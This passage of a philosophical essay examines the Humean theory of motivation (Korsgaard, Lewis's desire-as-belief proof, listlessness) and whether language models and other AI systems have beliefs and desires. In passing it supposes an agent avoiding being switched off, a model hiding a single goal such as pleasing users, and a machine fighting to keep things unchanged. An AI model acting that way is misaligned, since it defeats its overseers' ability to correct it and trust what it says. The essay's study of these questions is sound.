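Christine Korsgaard, a Harvard philosopher who defends a version of Kant's ethics, tried to show that Humeans argued in the wrong order. Her paper separates two doubts about practical reason, which Russell sets out in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*. Content scepticism is the doubt that reason can tell anyone what to aim at, as opposed to how to get it. Motivational scepticism is the doubt that reason can move anyone. Hume seems to argue from motivation to content, concluding that morality can't be a product of reason because reason can't move people by itself.

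Korsgaard (1986), in *Skepticism about practical reason*, argues that motivational scepticism always depends on content scepticism. Suppose reason contains a principle about what to aim at, such as Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. A fully rational person would be moved by this principle, because responding to reasons is part of being rational. Someone who accepted it but was not moved by it would be irrational, and her indifference would not be evidence against the principle, just as a mistake in addition is not evidence against arithmetic. A sceptic must therefore show on other grounds that there is no such principle.

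Korsgaard points out that people can fail to respond even to the kind of reasoning that Humeans accept. In a rage or in grief, a person may know exactly how to get what she wants and not do it. We still count working out how to get things as a kind of reasoning. Reasoning can motivate people only so far as they are rational, and this applies to reasoning about whether to keep a promise as much as to reasoning about how to cure an infection.

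A Humean can accept all of this and still ask for an example of such a principle, because Korsgaard's argument is conditional and doesn't show that reason has any content of this kind. The argument also explains little about psychology. Even if a rational person is by definition someone whom the principle moves, we still don't know what enables it to move her. Sinhababu would say that a desire does. Korsgaard does rule out a popular inference, from the fact that moral arguments don't move some people to the conclusion that reason never motivates.

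### The regress argument

Some anti-Humeans argue that the Humean theory itself needs a step that no desire explains. Their argument is modeled on a dialogue Lewis Carroll published in 1895. Achilles gives a tortoise two premises, and the tortoise accepts both but not the conclusion that follows. Achilles asks it to accept a third premise, that if the first two are true, then so is the conclusion. The tortoise agrees, but asks why it should accept the conclusion now. Achilles adds a fourth premise connecting the first three to the conclusion, and so on without end. The usual moral is that a rule of inference can't be just another premise, and that at some point a reasoner has to draw the conclusion.

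Ruth could get stuck in the same way. She wants to be well and believes that an antibiotic would cure her. Suppose this isn't enough to make her want the antibiotic, and she must also want to take the means to her ends. Call this extra desire $D_1$. Taking the antibiotic would satisfy $D_1$, but that is just another fact about how to get something she wants. If she needed $D_1$ to get from wanting to be well to wanting the antibiotic, she needs another desire, $D_2$, to get from $D_1$ to wanting the antibiotic. $D_2$ would require $D_3$, and so on without end, so she would never come to want the antibiotic. Ruth's desire and belief must therefore be able to combine without the help of a further desire.

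The Humean should concede this. Being disposed to take the means to one's ends isn't another end, just as a chess program's rule of playing the highest-scoring move isn't another score. Smith explains why no further desire is needed. According to Cox (2020), he thinks that a desire for a means consists at least partly of the desire for the end and the belief about how to get it. On this view, when Ruth's wish to be well and her belief about the antibiotic combine in the right way, she already wants the antibiotic, so she doesn't need $D_1$ as well.

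This concession doesn't help the anti-Humean very much. Ruth still started with a desire to be well, and the regress gives no reason to think that she could have started with beliefs alone. But the concession does help the anti-Humean answer one objection. If Maya goes from believing that she ought to help her friend to wanting to help, a Humean may insist that she must also have wanted to do what she ought. The anti-Humean can now ask why this step needs an extra desire when Ruth's didn't. The Humean's best answer is that Ruth's step passes on a motivation she already had, while Maya's is supposed to create one. The regress can't settle whether minds ever take a step like Maya's.

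### Listlessness

Some people seem to keep their beliefs about what is good while losing the motivation to act on them. Michael Stocker wrote in 1979 that tiredness, despair or a sense of futility can leave someone seeing all the good to be done but lacking the will to do it. Alfred Mele gives the example of Eve, whose husband and children have died unexpectedly. She still believes she has a duty to keep looking after her sick uncle, but she has no motivation to do it.

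If Eve is possible, then moral belief does not guarantee motivation. A defender of the view that it does might reply that Eve no longer really believes she has a duty. A review of Mele in the Brown Electronic Article Review Service explains why this reply is desperate. Listlessness could presumably rob any moral belief of its force, so if a belief that could lose its force in this way was never genuine, nobody has ever had a genuine moral belief.

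Most of the anti-Humean positions are more flexible. On Korsgaard's and Scanlon's views, Eve's judgement would move her if she were fully rational, and grief has made her less than fully rational. Dancy distinguishes beliefs that must motivate from beliefs that can fail to motivate but do so in their own right when they succeed, and he needs only the second kind. McDowell could say that grief has dulled Eve's view of her uncle's needs. This may be true of some grieving people, but Stocker argued that others see other people's needs as clearly as ever.

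Smith argues that if Eve's belief can exist without motivating her, then it was never the source of her motivation, even when she visited her uncle every week, and that her motivation must have come from a separate desire. Swartzer (2015), in *Humean Externalism and the Argument from Depression*, shows that the same inference would rule out desires as sources of motivation, because a desire can also exist without motivating. Swartzer quotes Russell Goddard, who had electroshock treatment to prepare for his son's wedding and then couldn't get out of bed to go. Missing it broke his heart, so it is natural to think he wanted very much to be there.

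It is hard to believe that Goddard had stopped caring about his son, and so hard to believe that he had no desire to go. The Humean might say instead that he had a little motivation, too weak to notice. Or he might have been sure that he would fail if he tried, in which case Mele would say that he wished to go but didn't desire to. Swartzer points out that an anti-Humean can likewise say that Eve may have a little motivation that she can't detect, or may be convinced that nothing she tries will work.

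If desires are dispositions, Goddard is best described as having the desire while his illness blocked it, just as a glass packed in foam is still fragile. But the anti-Humean can then say that Eve's belief also disposes her to visit her uncle, and that grief has blocked this disposition. Listlessness therefore refutes only the claim that moral beliefs always motivate. Eve may also be unrealistic, since Swartzer mentions psychological evidence that depressed people mainly lose the motivation to look after themselves and keep more of their moral motivation.

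### Lewis's proof against desire as belief

The philosopher David Lewis thought he could refute one kind of anti-Humean with mathematics. *Desire as belief* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1988) begins with a philosophy department choosing between two job candidates. Neiss is friendly and sensible, and Meane is neither, but Meane is slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that this would be good. The anti-Humean says that a belief has moved you against your desires. Lewis replies that some desires are warm and others are cold, and that you acted on a cold desire to hire the best candidate.

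The anti-Humean might answer that this cold desire is nothing over and above your belief about what would be good. Lewis turned this answer into an equation. Let $A$ be a proposition, such as "Meane gets the job", and let $A^\circ$ (pronounced "A-halo") be the proposition that $A$ would be good. $C$ stands for credence, or degree of belief, which runs from 0 to 1. $V(A)$ is how much a rational person values $A$, measured on the same scale. The desire-as-belief thesis is that for every $A$,

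$$V(A) = C(A^\circ).$$

If you are 70% sure that it would be good for Meane to get the job, you want it to degree 0.7. The thesis must hold at all times, including after you learn something new.

Lewis also assumed that learning that $A$ is true doesn't change how much you value it. Philosophers call this invariance. It is plausible on his picture because the value of $A$ is an average over the ways $A$ might come true, weighted by how likely each way is *given* $A$. These weights stay the same when you learn that $A$ is true.

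Now suppose that you learn $A$. By the desire-as-belief thesis, your new value for $A$ is your new credence in $A^\circ$, which is $C(A^\circ \mid A)$, the credence you had in $A^\circ$ on the assumption that $A$ is true. By invariance, this must equal your old value for $A$, which was $C(A^\circ)$. So

$$C(A^\circ \mid A) = C(A^\circ).$$

In other words, $A$ and $A^\circ$ must be independent, so finding out whether Meane got the job doesn't change your credence that it would be good. You might well start with such credences. But the thesis requires the two to stay independent whatever you learn, which is impossible.

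Suppose you think four possibilities are equally likely: $A$ and $A^\circ$ are both true, only $A$ is true, only $A^\circ$ is true, or neither is true. A colleague who knows the facts then tells you only that at least one of $A$ and $A^\circ$ is true. This rules out the last possibility and raises your credence in each of the other three from 1/4 to 1/3.

| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after |
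|---|---|---|
| Meane gets the job, and it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane gets the job, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane doesn't get the job, but it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane doesn't get the job, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

Before your colleague's hint, your credence that Meane's getting the job would be good is 1/2, and it is also 1/2 on the assumption that Meane gets the job. Its being good is therefore independent of its happening, as the thesis requires. After the hint, your credence that it would be good is 2/3, since it would be good in two of the three remaining possibilities. But if you assume that Meane gets the job, only the first two possibilities are left, and it would be good in one of them, so your credence on that assumption is still 1/2. According to desire as belief, you now value Meane's getting the job at 2/3 but would value it at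 1/2 if you learned that it had happened. Invariance requires these values to be the same.

The argument doesn't require the four possibilities to be equally likely. Unless the person was already certain about $A$ or about $A^\circ$, learning that at least one of them is true raises the credence in $A^\circ$, by dividing it by $C(A \vee A^\circ)$, which is less than 1. It doesn't change the credence in $A^\circ$ given $A$, because it rules out no possibility in which $A$ is true. Lewis's 1988 proof used a more complicated kind of update, and he published a simpler argument in 1996. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, add that weakening the thesis so that desire only roughly matches credence, or is proportional to it, doesn't help, because some updates drive the two sides far apart.

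### Replies to the proof

The table also shows where the conflict comes from. The credence that Meane's appointment would be good includes the third possibility, in which Meane doesn't get the job. The value of the appointment, as Lewis understands it, is an average over only the possibilities in which Meane does. In Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, the proposed repair is to make the belief conditional as well:

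$$V(A) = C(A^\circ \mid A).$$

You now value Meane's getting the job at 1/2 before the hint, after the hint, and once you learn that Meane got the job, so the contradiction disappears.

Lewis replied in 1996 that Price's equation amounts to a different and more extreme theory. It says there is a single proposition, roughly "something objectively good happens", and a rational person wants $A$ exactly to the degree that $A$ would make this proposition likely. Rational people with the same evidence and the same starting credences would then all want the same things. Lewis didn't try to refute this theory, but he called it the wrong form of anti-Humeanism. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, suggests that Price can avoid the extreme theory, because the proposition that plays the role of the good could differ between people.

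Campbell also argues that the original equation survives, because anyone who accepts it must treat $A^\circ$ as a disguised conditional rather than a separate proposition that could overlap with $A$ in the way the table shows. This defence is riskier than Price's because it has to dispute Lewis's 1976 argument that no proposition can have a credence that always matches a conditional credence. Campbell regards Lewis's result as controversial, but Price doesn't need to dispute it, since Price's equation uses the conditional credence directly.

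John Broome objected that the thesis was never a sensible one for anti-Humeans to hold, because it leaves out how good things are. Someone may be 99% sure that it would be good to find a coin on the pavement and only 60% sure that it would be good to try a new treatment for her son's cancer. She doesn't want the coin more. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposes that a rational person values $A$ at its expected goodness,

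$$V(A) = \sum_i i \cdot C(G_i \mid A),$$

where $G_i$ is the proposition that the world is good to degree $i$. If Meane's appointment has a 60% chance of making the world good to degree 10 and a 40% chance of making it good to degree 5, its value is 8.

*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2015) gives an example of what goes wrong without degrees of goodness. Suppose your friends Ann and Bob fall off a boat, and your credence is 0.9 that saving Ann would be good and 0.95 that saving both would be good. On Lewis's equation, you should want to save both only about 5% more than Ann alone. Most people would want it about twice as much. This is a better argument against the equation than Lewis's proof, because it doesn't depend on invariance.

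Bradley and Stefánsson also think that invariance is false. In the decision theory Lewis used, the value of $A$ can be understood as how welcome the news of $A$ would be. If you are almost certain to survive the day, learning that you will is hardly news, and once you are certain, the value of surviving falls to neutral. Their interpretation fits someone hoping for an outcome more closely than it fits a mother who knows that her child is safe and still cares about that as much as ever. So an anti-Humean would do better not to rely on this interpretation alone.

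Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, give a more general reason to doubt invariance. If you treat propositions about plain facts as independent of propositions about value, and learn only plain facts, the desire-as-belief thesis and invariance can both hold, at least for your desires about plain facts. The trouble in the table starts with the hint that either Meane got the job or it would be good, which mixes fact and value. After that hint, learning that Meane got the job should make you less confident that it would be good, because Meane getting the job is enough to explain why the hint was true. Your credence falls from 2/3 to 1/2, and it is reasonable for your desire to fall with it. Bradley and List conclude that whenever Lewis's argument is valid, its assumption of invariance is implausible.

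Hájek and Pettit accept invariance but question Lewis's assumption that $A^\circ$ is the same proposition for everybody, before and after every update. On some theories, "good" works a little like "here". If "it would be good for Meane to get the job" means that the speaker approves of it, the sentence expresses a different proposition when a different person says it, or when the same person's attitudes change. The proof then fails, because $A^\circ$ needn't be the same proposition after the hint as before. Lewis anticipated this reply and thought it was too easy, since some proposition with the right credence can nearly always be found. Hájek and Pettit answer that the reply succeeds even if it is easy. A drawback is that two people who argue about whether the appointment is good may only be reporting their own attitudes. They think "right" is a more promising case, because many philosophers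 already hold that the right action depends on what the person acting has reason to expect.

### Which anti-Humean views escape

Lewis's proof works only against views that accept invariance and tie the strength of a desire to the credence in one fixed proposition about goodness. Some besire theories do both. The proof applies, for example, if the host's view of the newcomer is a single state whose strength is both how confident he is that he ought to go over and how much he wants to. Lewis said he regarded talk of states with a double role as equivalent to talk of desires necessarily connected to beliefs. A besire theorist could avoid the proof by adopting Price's equation or Broome's, or by letting the content of the besire vary with the person who has it.

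Nagel and Scanlon can escape Lewis's proof more easily, because their theories are about reasons, which vary in strength. Priya may be certain that she has a reason to learn Italian but think it a weak one and be only weakly moved by it. This is close to Broome's view, which separates confidence from importance. Korsgaard's argument doesn't equate credence with desire, so the proof doesn't refute it. *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997), by Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek, suggests that decision theory may be unable to express what anti-Humeans mean. McDowell could adopt this suggestion, since a number between 0 and 1 poorly represents a virtuous person's understanding of a situation. The proof also allows the simple claim that anyone who is *certain* that something would be good has some desire for it, because learning that the thing has happened doesn't change the certainty,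 though listlessness threatens that claim more than the proof does.

Even the equation that Lewis attacked does not clearly conflict with the Humean theory of motivation. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that it describes how a *rational* person's desires and beliefs fit together, and Smith allows that rationality may require certain desires to accompany certain beliefs. Smith could therefore accept Broome's equation and still agree with Lewis that a cold desire to hire the best philosopher, not a belief, made you vote for Meane.

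## Whether there can be beliefs without desires

Ruth and Tom have the same medical beliefs, but only Ruth wants to be cured. If no belief necessitates a desire, it may seem that we could remove Tom's other desires one at a time until he wanted nothing but still knew everything he knew before. He would then be a pure believer, and a machine like him would be strongly inert.

The separability claim doesn't imply that a pure believer is possible. A football team can play without any one of its eleven players, but not with none of them. Similarly, Tom might be able to do without any given desire but still need some desires to believe anything. Several influential theories of belief imply that he would need some.

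### Belief as a guide to action

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s that a belief is a map by which we steer. He also worked out how to measure the strength of a belief from what it leads someone to do. Suppose a walker at a crossroads takes the road he thinks is probably right, and then sees a farmer across the fields who could tell him for certain. Let $r$ be the value to him of reaching the right place, $w$ the value of reaching the wrong one, and $p$ his confidence that he is on the right road. Carrying on is worth $pr + (1-p)w$. Asking is worth $r - c$, where $c$ is the trouble of crossing the fields. If $c$ is the most trouble he would go to, the two options are equally good, and so

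$$p = 1 - \frac{c}{r - w}.$$

If the right place is worth 10 to him, the wrong place is worth 0, and he would put up with at most 2 units of trouble, he is 80% confident. But if he doesn't care where he ends up, $r$ equals $w$ and the formula divides by zero. He won't cross the fields however unsure he is, so we can't infer his confidence from his behaviour.

In *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, Wilder points to a later result of the same kind by the statistician Leonard Savage. Savage showed that anyone with sufficiently coherent preferences acts as if she were maximising the expected value of something, given some set of probabilities, which we can call her beliefs. He had to assume that she isn't indifferent between all outcomes, because any probabilities would fit someone who was.

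This shows only that an indifferent person's choices don't reveal her beliefs, and she might still have some. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker's 1984 definition of belief rules this out by defining belief in terms of action and desire. For him, believing that it is raining means being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if it were raining and your other beliefs were true. He defined desire in terms of belief in the same way. A being with no desires has nothing to satisfy, so on this definition nothing about it could count as believing that it is raining rather than dry.

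Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett held a similar view, interpretationism, on which a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them is a good way to make sense of its behaviour. The two have to be attributed together. A man who leaves his umbrella at home may expect a dry day and want to stay dry, or he may expect rain and want to get wet. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, say that on this view belief and desire are a "package deal".

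Most philosophers of mind probably accept some form of representationalism instead, according to a survey that *AI Wellbeing* quotes. On this view, having a belief depends on the believer's internal states, and not only on how she is disposed to behave. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss five conditions that philosophers have placed on mental representation, none of which refers to desire. An internal state may have to carry information about the world, affect what the system does, take part in sensible reasoning, share the structure of what it represents, or result from a selection process such as evolution or training.

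Their main example is a small language model called Othello-GPT. Researchers trained it on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without including the rules or the board. They then trained a second program, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. The model did equally well on games that began with an opening move left out of its training, so it hadn't simply memorized games.

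Goldstein and Levinstein don't conclude that a model like Othello-GPT has beliefs, because they think belief also requires robust dispositions to act. But whether an inert machine's internal states count as beliefs matters less. Othello-GPT keeps track of the board, which it has to do to produce legal moves. It would play just as well if we called its states "representations" instead, as a functionalist might insist.

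The functionalist might still ask what makes these states *meant* to fit the board if the model wants nothing. The best answer is that training adjusted the model whenever it predicted the next move badly. Only the researchers wanted accurate predictions. Similarly, Ramsey's map guides the walker, but only the walker wants to get anywhere.

### The Weather Watchers

Galen Strawson attacked the link between mind and behaviour in *Mental Reality* (1994). He imagined the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures that live rooted to the ground and take a deep interest in the local weather. One of them might see dark clouds, expect rain and hope it will pass. But the Weather Watchers can't move or make a sound, and they aren't even disposed to. If they are possible, Stalnaker's definition of belief is wrong.

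Strawson didn't intend the Weather Watchers as pure believers, since he allowed them desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him among the defenders of the pleasure-based view of desire, so a Weather Watcher wants sunshine because it would enjoy it. But it isn't disposed to do anything about the weather. If the case is coherent, it shows that a mind could have beliefs without any desire, in the thin sense, to change its surroundings.

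Strawson's Weather Watchers example doesn't quite show that a believer could be strongly inert. *Whimsical Desires* (Milligan 2007) explains that Strawson was concerned with overt, public behaviour, which excludes things like mental arithmetic. A Weather Watcher that set out to predict tomorrow's temperature, and kept returning to the problem until it had an answer, would have a goal that directed its thinking. To be strongly inert, it would have to let its thoughts come and go without steering them.

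A functionalist could reply that the Weather Watchers do have dispositions to act, because they would walk towards the sunshine if they had legs. Strawson answers that the conditions for triggering a disposition can't include turning the thing into an agent. Otherwise, if Milligan has a disposition to applaud at the end of *Tristan and Isolde*, a pile of the chemicals in Milligan's body has it too, since the pile would applaud if someone arranged it in the right way. This seems right, and it also applies to machines. The fact that a program built around a predictor would pursue goals doesn't show that the predictor already has them.

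It is harder for Strawson to explain what makes a Weather Watcher's thought a belief about rain, when nothing it does could ever depend on rain. He would appeal to its conscious experience, because he thinks nothing without consciousness can have beliefs or desires. This makes the Weather Watchers a poor model for an inert machine, since on his view a machine that experiences nothing has no beliefs, however accurate its forecasts. If we reject that view, we need another account of what the Weather Watchers' thoughts are about.

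### People who lose their drive

People with a rare kind of brain damage resemble pure believers in some ways. The French neurologist Dominique Laplane called the condition loss of psychic self-activation, and other neurologists call it auto-activation deficit or, following Michel Habib, athymhormia. According to *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, patients show almost no initiative, rarely move or speak unless prompted, and lose interest in what used to motivate them. They also describe a mental emptiness, because their thoughts no longer start by themselves. The usual cause is damage on both sides of the brain to the basal ganglia, a group of deep structures that work with the frontal lobes. Richard Levy and Bruno Dubois classify the condition as one of three kinds of apathy, alongside an emotional kind and a cognitive kind that affects planning.

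In 1989 Laplane and colleagues described eight patients who had lost their drive but kept their intellectual abilities after poisoning or a lack of oxygen damaged the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain. Many other patients with this syndrome also have trouble with planning, working memory or switching between tasks. *Disrupted Auto-Activation, Dysexecutive and Confabulating Syndrome* (De Witte, Engelborghs and colleagues, 2008) describes a patient who lost initiative after a stroke damaged the thalamus on both sides and the putamen on the right. The patient also had trouble with planning and control, and confabulated (produced false memories without intending to deceive). Loss of drive therefore often comes with cognitive impairment, but some patients lose their drive with no measurable loss of cognitive ability.

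Prompting partly and temporarily reverses the condition. *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy* describes patients who stay quietly in the same place all day, and notes a sharp contrast between how little they do on their own and how they respond to other people. This makes them look a little like Google Maps, which gives a result when someone types in an address and otherwise does nothing.

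It is less clear that these patients have no desires. People with adynamia, a broader term for lack of drive after brain injury, often know what they want to do and talk about their plans, as *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* points out, but they can't get started. Their desires may be intact but blocked, like Russell Goddard's wish to go to his son's wedding. Patients with the full syndrome are usually emotionally flat as well, which suggests a deeper loss, but someone who answers when spoken to still has some disposition to cooperate. Some patients also develop repetitive behaviour that looks like obsessive-compulsive disorder. These patients are therefore closer to weak inertness than to strong inertness. They are no problem for the functionalist either, because their beliefs still guide what they do when somebody prompts them.

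The comparison with machines is also imperfect because these patients' intellects formed before the damage. A child learns to talk partly because she wants things from other people, and a chemist learns chemistry because she is curious or needs a job. The syndrome shows that an intellect can survive the loss of most motivation, but not that one could develop without any. A language model needs curiosity less, since the training algorithm chooses the text and corrects the errors. But training may also give a model new goals, whereas the damage to the basal ganglia only removed motivation.

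The patients' mental emptiness suggests limits on what an inert intellect could do. A six-month research project requires noticing problems that nobody has asked about, which answering a question in a clinic does not. A program could keep prompting an inert model to take the next step, but the program and the model together would then be an agent.

### Whether language models have desires

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald 2024) considers the view that language models only pass on what people have written. On this view, a model is like a library, which contains a great deal of information but has no desires. Interpretationists may prefer to compare the models to librarians. They hold that a system has beliefs and desires if these explain its behavior well, even if it is not conscious or very intelligent.

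Language agents fit this description most easily. *AI Wellbeing* discusses a simulated village called Smallville, whose inhabitants are agents built on one of OpenAI's models. Each has a written backstory and a "memory stream", a file that records its observations and plans. One agent's backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what they would like to do there, and used their answers in its plans. Little besides the party connects these conversations, so an interpretationist has good grounds for saying the agent wanted to hold one, and it also counts as wanting this under Stalnaker's definition.

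But the desire was a sentence in a text file. If the programmers had deleted it, there would have been no reason to expect a party, even though the language model would have been the same. The desire therefore belongs to the agent as a whole, and the example doesn't show that the model had any desires of its own.

Simon Goldstein, who co-wrote *AI Wellbeing*, is more cautious in his later paper with Levinstein, which treats it as an open question whether language models have robust dispositions to act. They take seriously the way models behave in games and the long projects that coding agents complete, in which the agent breaks a goal into parts, tests its work and tries again when a plan fails. But they give three reasons for doubt:

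- An agent's goals come from the user's instructions.
- Each session starts from a blank slate.
- Training produces a patchwork of shallow tendencies with no clear order of priority.

The first reason is weak, because a desire that comes from someone else is still a desire. An assistant may want to finish a report only because her boss asked for it. The second reason depends on how developers build the agent, and the inhabitants of Smallville already had memories that lasted from day to day. The third reason is more serious, since an interpretationist needs a reasonably coherent set of goals to attribute.

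Goldstein and Levinstein think the biggest threat is instability, because a small change in the wording of a question can change what a model does. They suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a good poem. Or perhaps the model has a single goal in every conversation, such as pleasing the user, and says different things because it doesn't always say what it believes. The choice between these replies matters a great deal for safety. If the first is right, a model's desires last only as long as the conversation, whereas the second implies that every copy of the model has the same desire, which people could easily miss.

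*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) examines what the mind would be if a language model had one. The candidates are the single running conversation, the character (or "persona") the model plays within one conversation, and the persona it can play across many conversations. Until we know which of these would be the mind, the question "does the model want anything?" may have several answers.

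Wilder thinks it is useful to attribute beliefs to a system if its behaviour is coherent enough, and recommends Goldstein and Lederman's *What Does ChatGPT Want?* as a guide to applying such ideas to language models. Wilder and a student, Khurram Yamin, tested for coherence in simple decisions. Suppose a model reads a patient's notes, estimates the chance of an infection and chooses a treatment. Once we know the estimate, finding out whether the patient is infected shouldn't help us predict the model's choice. If it does, the model was using information that its estimate left out. Strong models come close to passing this kind of test. But the task determines which outcomes count as good, so passing is better evidence that a model has beliefs than that it has desires of its own.

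In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) looks at how a system learned instead of how it behaves, and argues that it has goals only if it learned to produce outputs for the sake of what they lead to. AlexNet, a program that labels photographs, learned by supervised learning. It produced a label for each picture, and an algorithm adjusted the program to bring its output closer to the correct label. Its output had no effect on which picture came next, so it couldn't learn to produce one label in order to set up another.

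DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games by reinforcement learning, is different. It kept an estimate $Q(s, a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each action, the algorithm moved this estimate in the direction of the error

$$R + \gamma Q(s', a') - Q(s, a),$$

where $R$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the new situation, $a'$ is the best action available there, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards as before. Suppose that opening a door scores nothing, and DQN estimates its value at 2. If the best action in the next room is worth 10 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the error is $0 + 9 - 2 = 7$, so the estimate goes up. DQN comes to open doors because of what is behind them, and Butlin says that it therefore has a goal.

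AlexNet is then a plausible example of something like belief without desire. Butlin points out that it meets the conditions the philosopher Fred Dretske proposed for behaviour governed by thought. It has an internal pattern that correlates with pictures of pandas, and it learned to answer "panda" because of that correlation. Butlin uses this to argue that Dretske's conditions are too weak for agency, but they may still be enough for a simple kind of belief.

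Butlin concludes that base models have no goals either, because their guesses don't affect the text they learn from. When people use a base model to write, its words become part of its next input, but it has never learned to take advantage of this. Butlin mentions that developers often use reinforcement learning afterward, but doesn't say whether this produces goals. By Butlin's conditions, it seems that it can, because the model's early words affect its later inputs and the algorithm scores the whole answer. The case is even clearer when developers train an agent on tasks with many steps, since what it does at one step changes what it faces at the next.

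Using Butlin's account to judge safety raises a serious problem. Suppose engineers record what a reinforcement learning agent does in every situation, and train a second system by supervised learning to copy it. Butlin says the copy has no goals, because it didn't learn its actions for the sake of their effects. Yet if the original avoids being switched off, so will a perfect copy. The two systems have the same desires in the thin sense, which depends on what a system is disposed to do and not on how it came to be that way. The same problem arises for base models, which learn by copying people.

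## What each theory implies for machine intelligence

The Humean theory gives people who hope to build an inert machine one reason for confidence and one for doubt. The reason for confidence is the separability claim, which holds that no belief necessitates a desire. If that is true, a machine could learn all of medicine without coming to want anybody cured, just as Tom could share Ruth's medical beliefs without wanting to get well. A system with no desires at all might not count as believing anything, but it might still work out the right treatment.

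The action claim is less encouraging, because if every action needs a desire, any machine that solves problems by acting has at least one. Suppose a machine trying to prove a theorem tests one lemma, finds that it doesn't help, and tests another. If these steps are actions, a Humean has to say that the machine wants to prove the theorem, so it isn't strongly inert. People disagree about whether such internal search counts as action. But a Humean who believes in a strongly inert problem-solver must hold that it never acts in the philosopher's sense, and that its answers happen in it as digestion happens in a person.

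Whether a capable AI can lack motivation also depends on how little a desire requires. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* suggests informally that an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. By this test, a robot that ends up making ice cream wherever you put it has making ice cream as one of its goals. Almost any reliable problem-solver would pass, but so would a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl wherever you release it, and it would be odd to conclude that the marble wants to be there.

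Jebari and Lundborg's *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* uses the stricter definition, which ties desire to belief. The marble has no beliefs, and if a lump of putty blocks its way, it stops. The theorem prover is a much better candidate for having desires, because it changes what it does when a lemma fails. A pocket calculator is more like the marble, because it turns 7 × 8 into 56 by a fixed series of steps and won't try another way to show the answer if part of the display is broken.

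A Humean can accept that a machine that computes by fixed steps could be strongly inert, however much information it contains. A machine that keeps adjusting its efforts until it gets a result desires that result in the thin sense. This desire may be very modest and end when the answer appears, so the machine could still be weakly inert.

### The orthogonality thesis and the case it leaves out

The best-known application of these ideas to AI is the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake rather than as a step towards another. A highly intelligent machine could therefore devote itself to counting the grains of sand on a beach or making as many paperclips as it can. By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at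 prediction, planning and means-end reasoning, which are useful whatever the goal. There are a few exceptions. For example, a machine that urgently wanted to be stupid would soon make itself less intelligent.

The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* argues that it is easy to misread as a claim that high intelligence is about equally likely to come with any set of motivations. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky likewise explains that the thesis requires at least one possible agent with each goal, but doesn't require every agent design to be able to have that goal.

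An obvious objection is that a very intelligent machine would discover truths that motivate it, so its goals couldn't vary freely. The Humean theory answers this objection, but Bostrom doesn't want to depend on Hume. He gives three ways in which the thesis could hold even if some beliefs motivate by themselves:

- The machine might have other desires strong enough to override whatever these beliefs make it want.
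- It might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate.
- It might be so alien that it has nothing much like human beliefs and desires, although it still pursues a goal.

The orthogonality thesis assumes that a machine has some goal. Every point on the graph represents both a level of intelligence and a goal, so a machine that wants nothing isn't on it. (A machine that wants nothing to *change* is on the graph, and might fight hard to keep things as they are.) Armstrong makes the assumption explicit. He defines artificial intelligence by its ability to achieve goals and adds in a footnote, "We need to assume it has goals, of course". The thesis is therefore not evidence for or against Karnofsky's view that a highly capable AI could lack goals.

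The arguments for the thesis don't settle the matter either. Yudkowsky asks us to imagine that aliens offer us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We could work out how to make a lot of them without special difficulty, so a machine could reason the same way because it wants paperclips for their own sake. This is a good argument that the same reasoning can serve different goals. But the people in the story want the money, so the example doesn't show that the reasoning could happen without any goal.

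Yudkowsky comes closer to the missing case when he points out that "Which plan would produce the most paperclips?" is a purely factual question. A machine might answer it and then do nothing. We would still need to know whether it could find the answer without wanting to find it, which is the same difficulty as with the theorem prover.

### Why indifference can't select an answer

It is tempting to picture a machine that wants nothing as one that considers all its options and doesn't mind which it takes. Decision theory shows what is wrong with this picture. A utility function $U$ gives each outcome $o$ a number for how much the agent prefers it. The expected utility of an option $a$ is the average of these numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is if the agent takes that option:

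$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o).$$

A totally indifferent agent assigns every outcome the same utility, $c$. Because the probabilities add up to 1, every option has the same expected utility, $EU(a) = c$.

Suppose an engineer asks a machine whether an old bridge would carry a 40-tonne lorry, and the machine is 97% sure that it wouldn't. If the machine is totally indifferent, it has no preference between "yes" and "no", despite that belief. A tie-breaking rule, such as giving the first answer on the list, would produce a reply, but the reply wouldn't depend on what the machine knows. The machine is useful only if something connects its knowledge to its answers.

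One way to do this is to give the machine a preference for accuracy. If a true answer is worth 1 and a false answer 0, "no" has an expected utility of 0.97 and "yes" has 0.03. This machine isn't strongly inert, because it prefers some answers to others. But it could be weakly inert, since its utility is the same whether the engineer then closes the bridge or ignores the warning.

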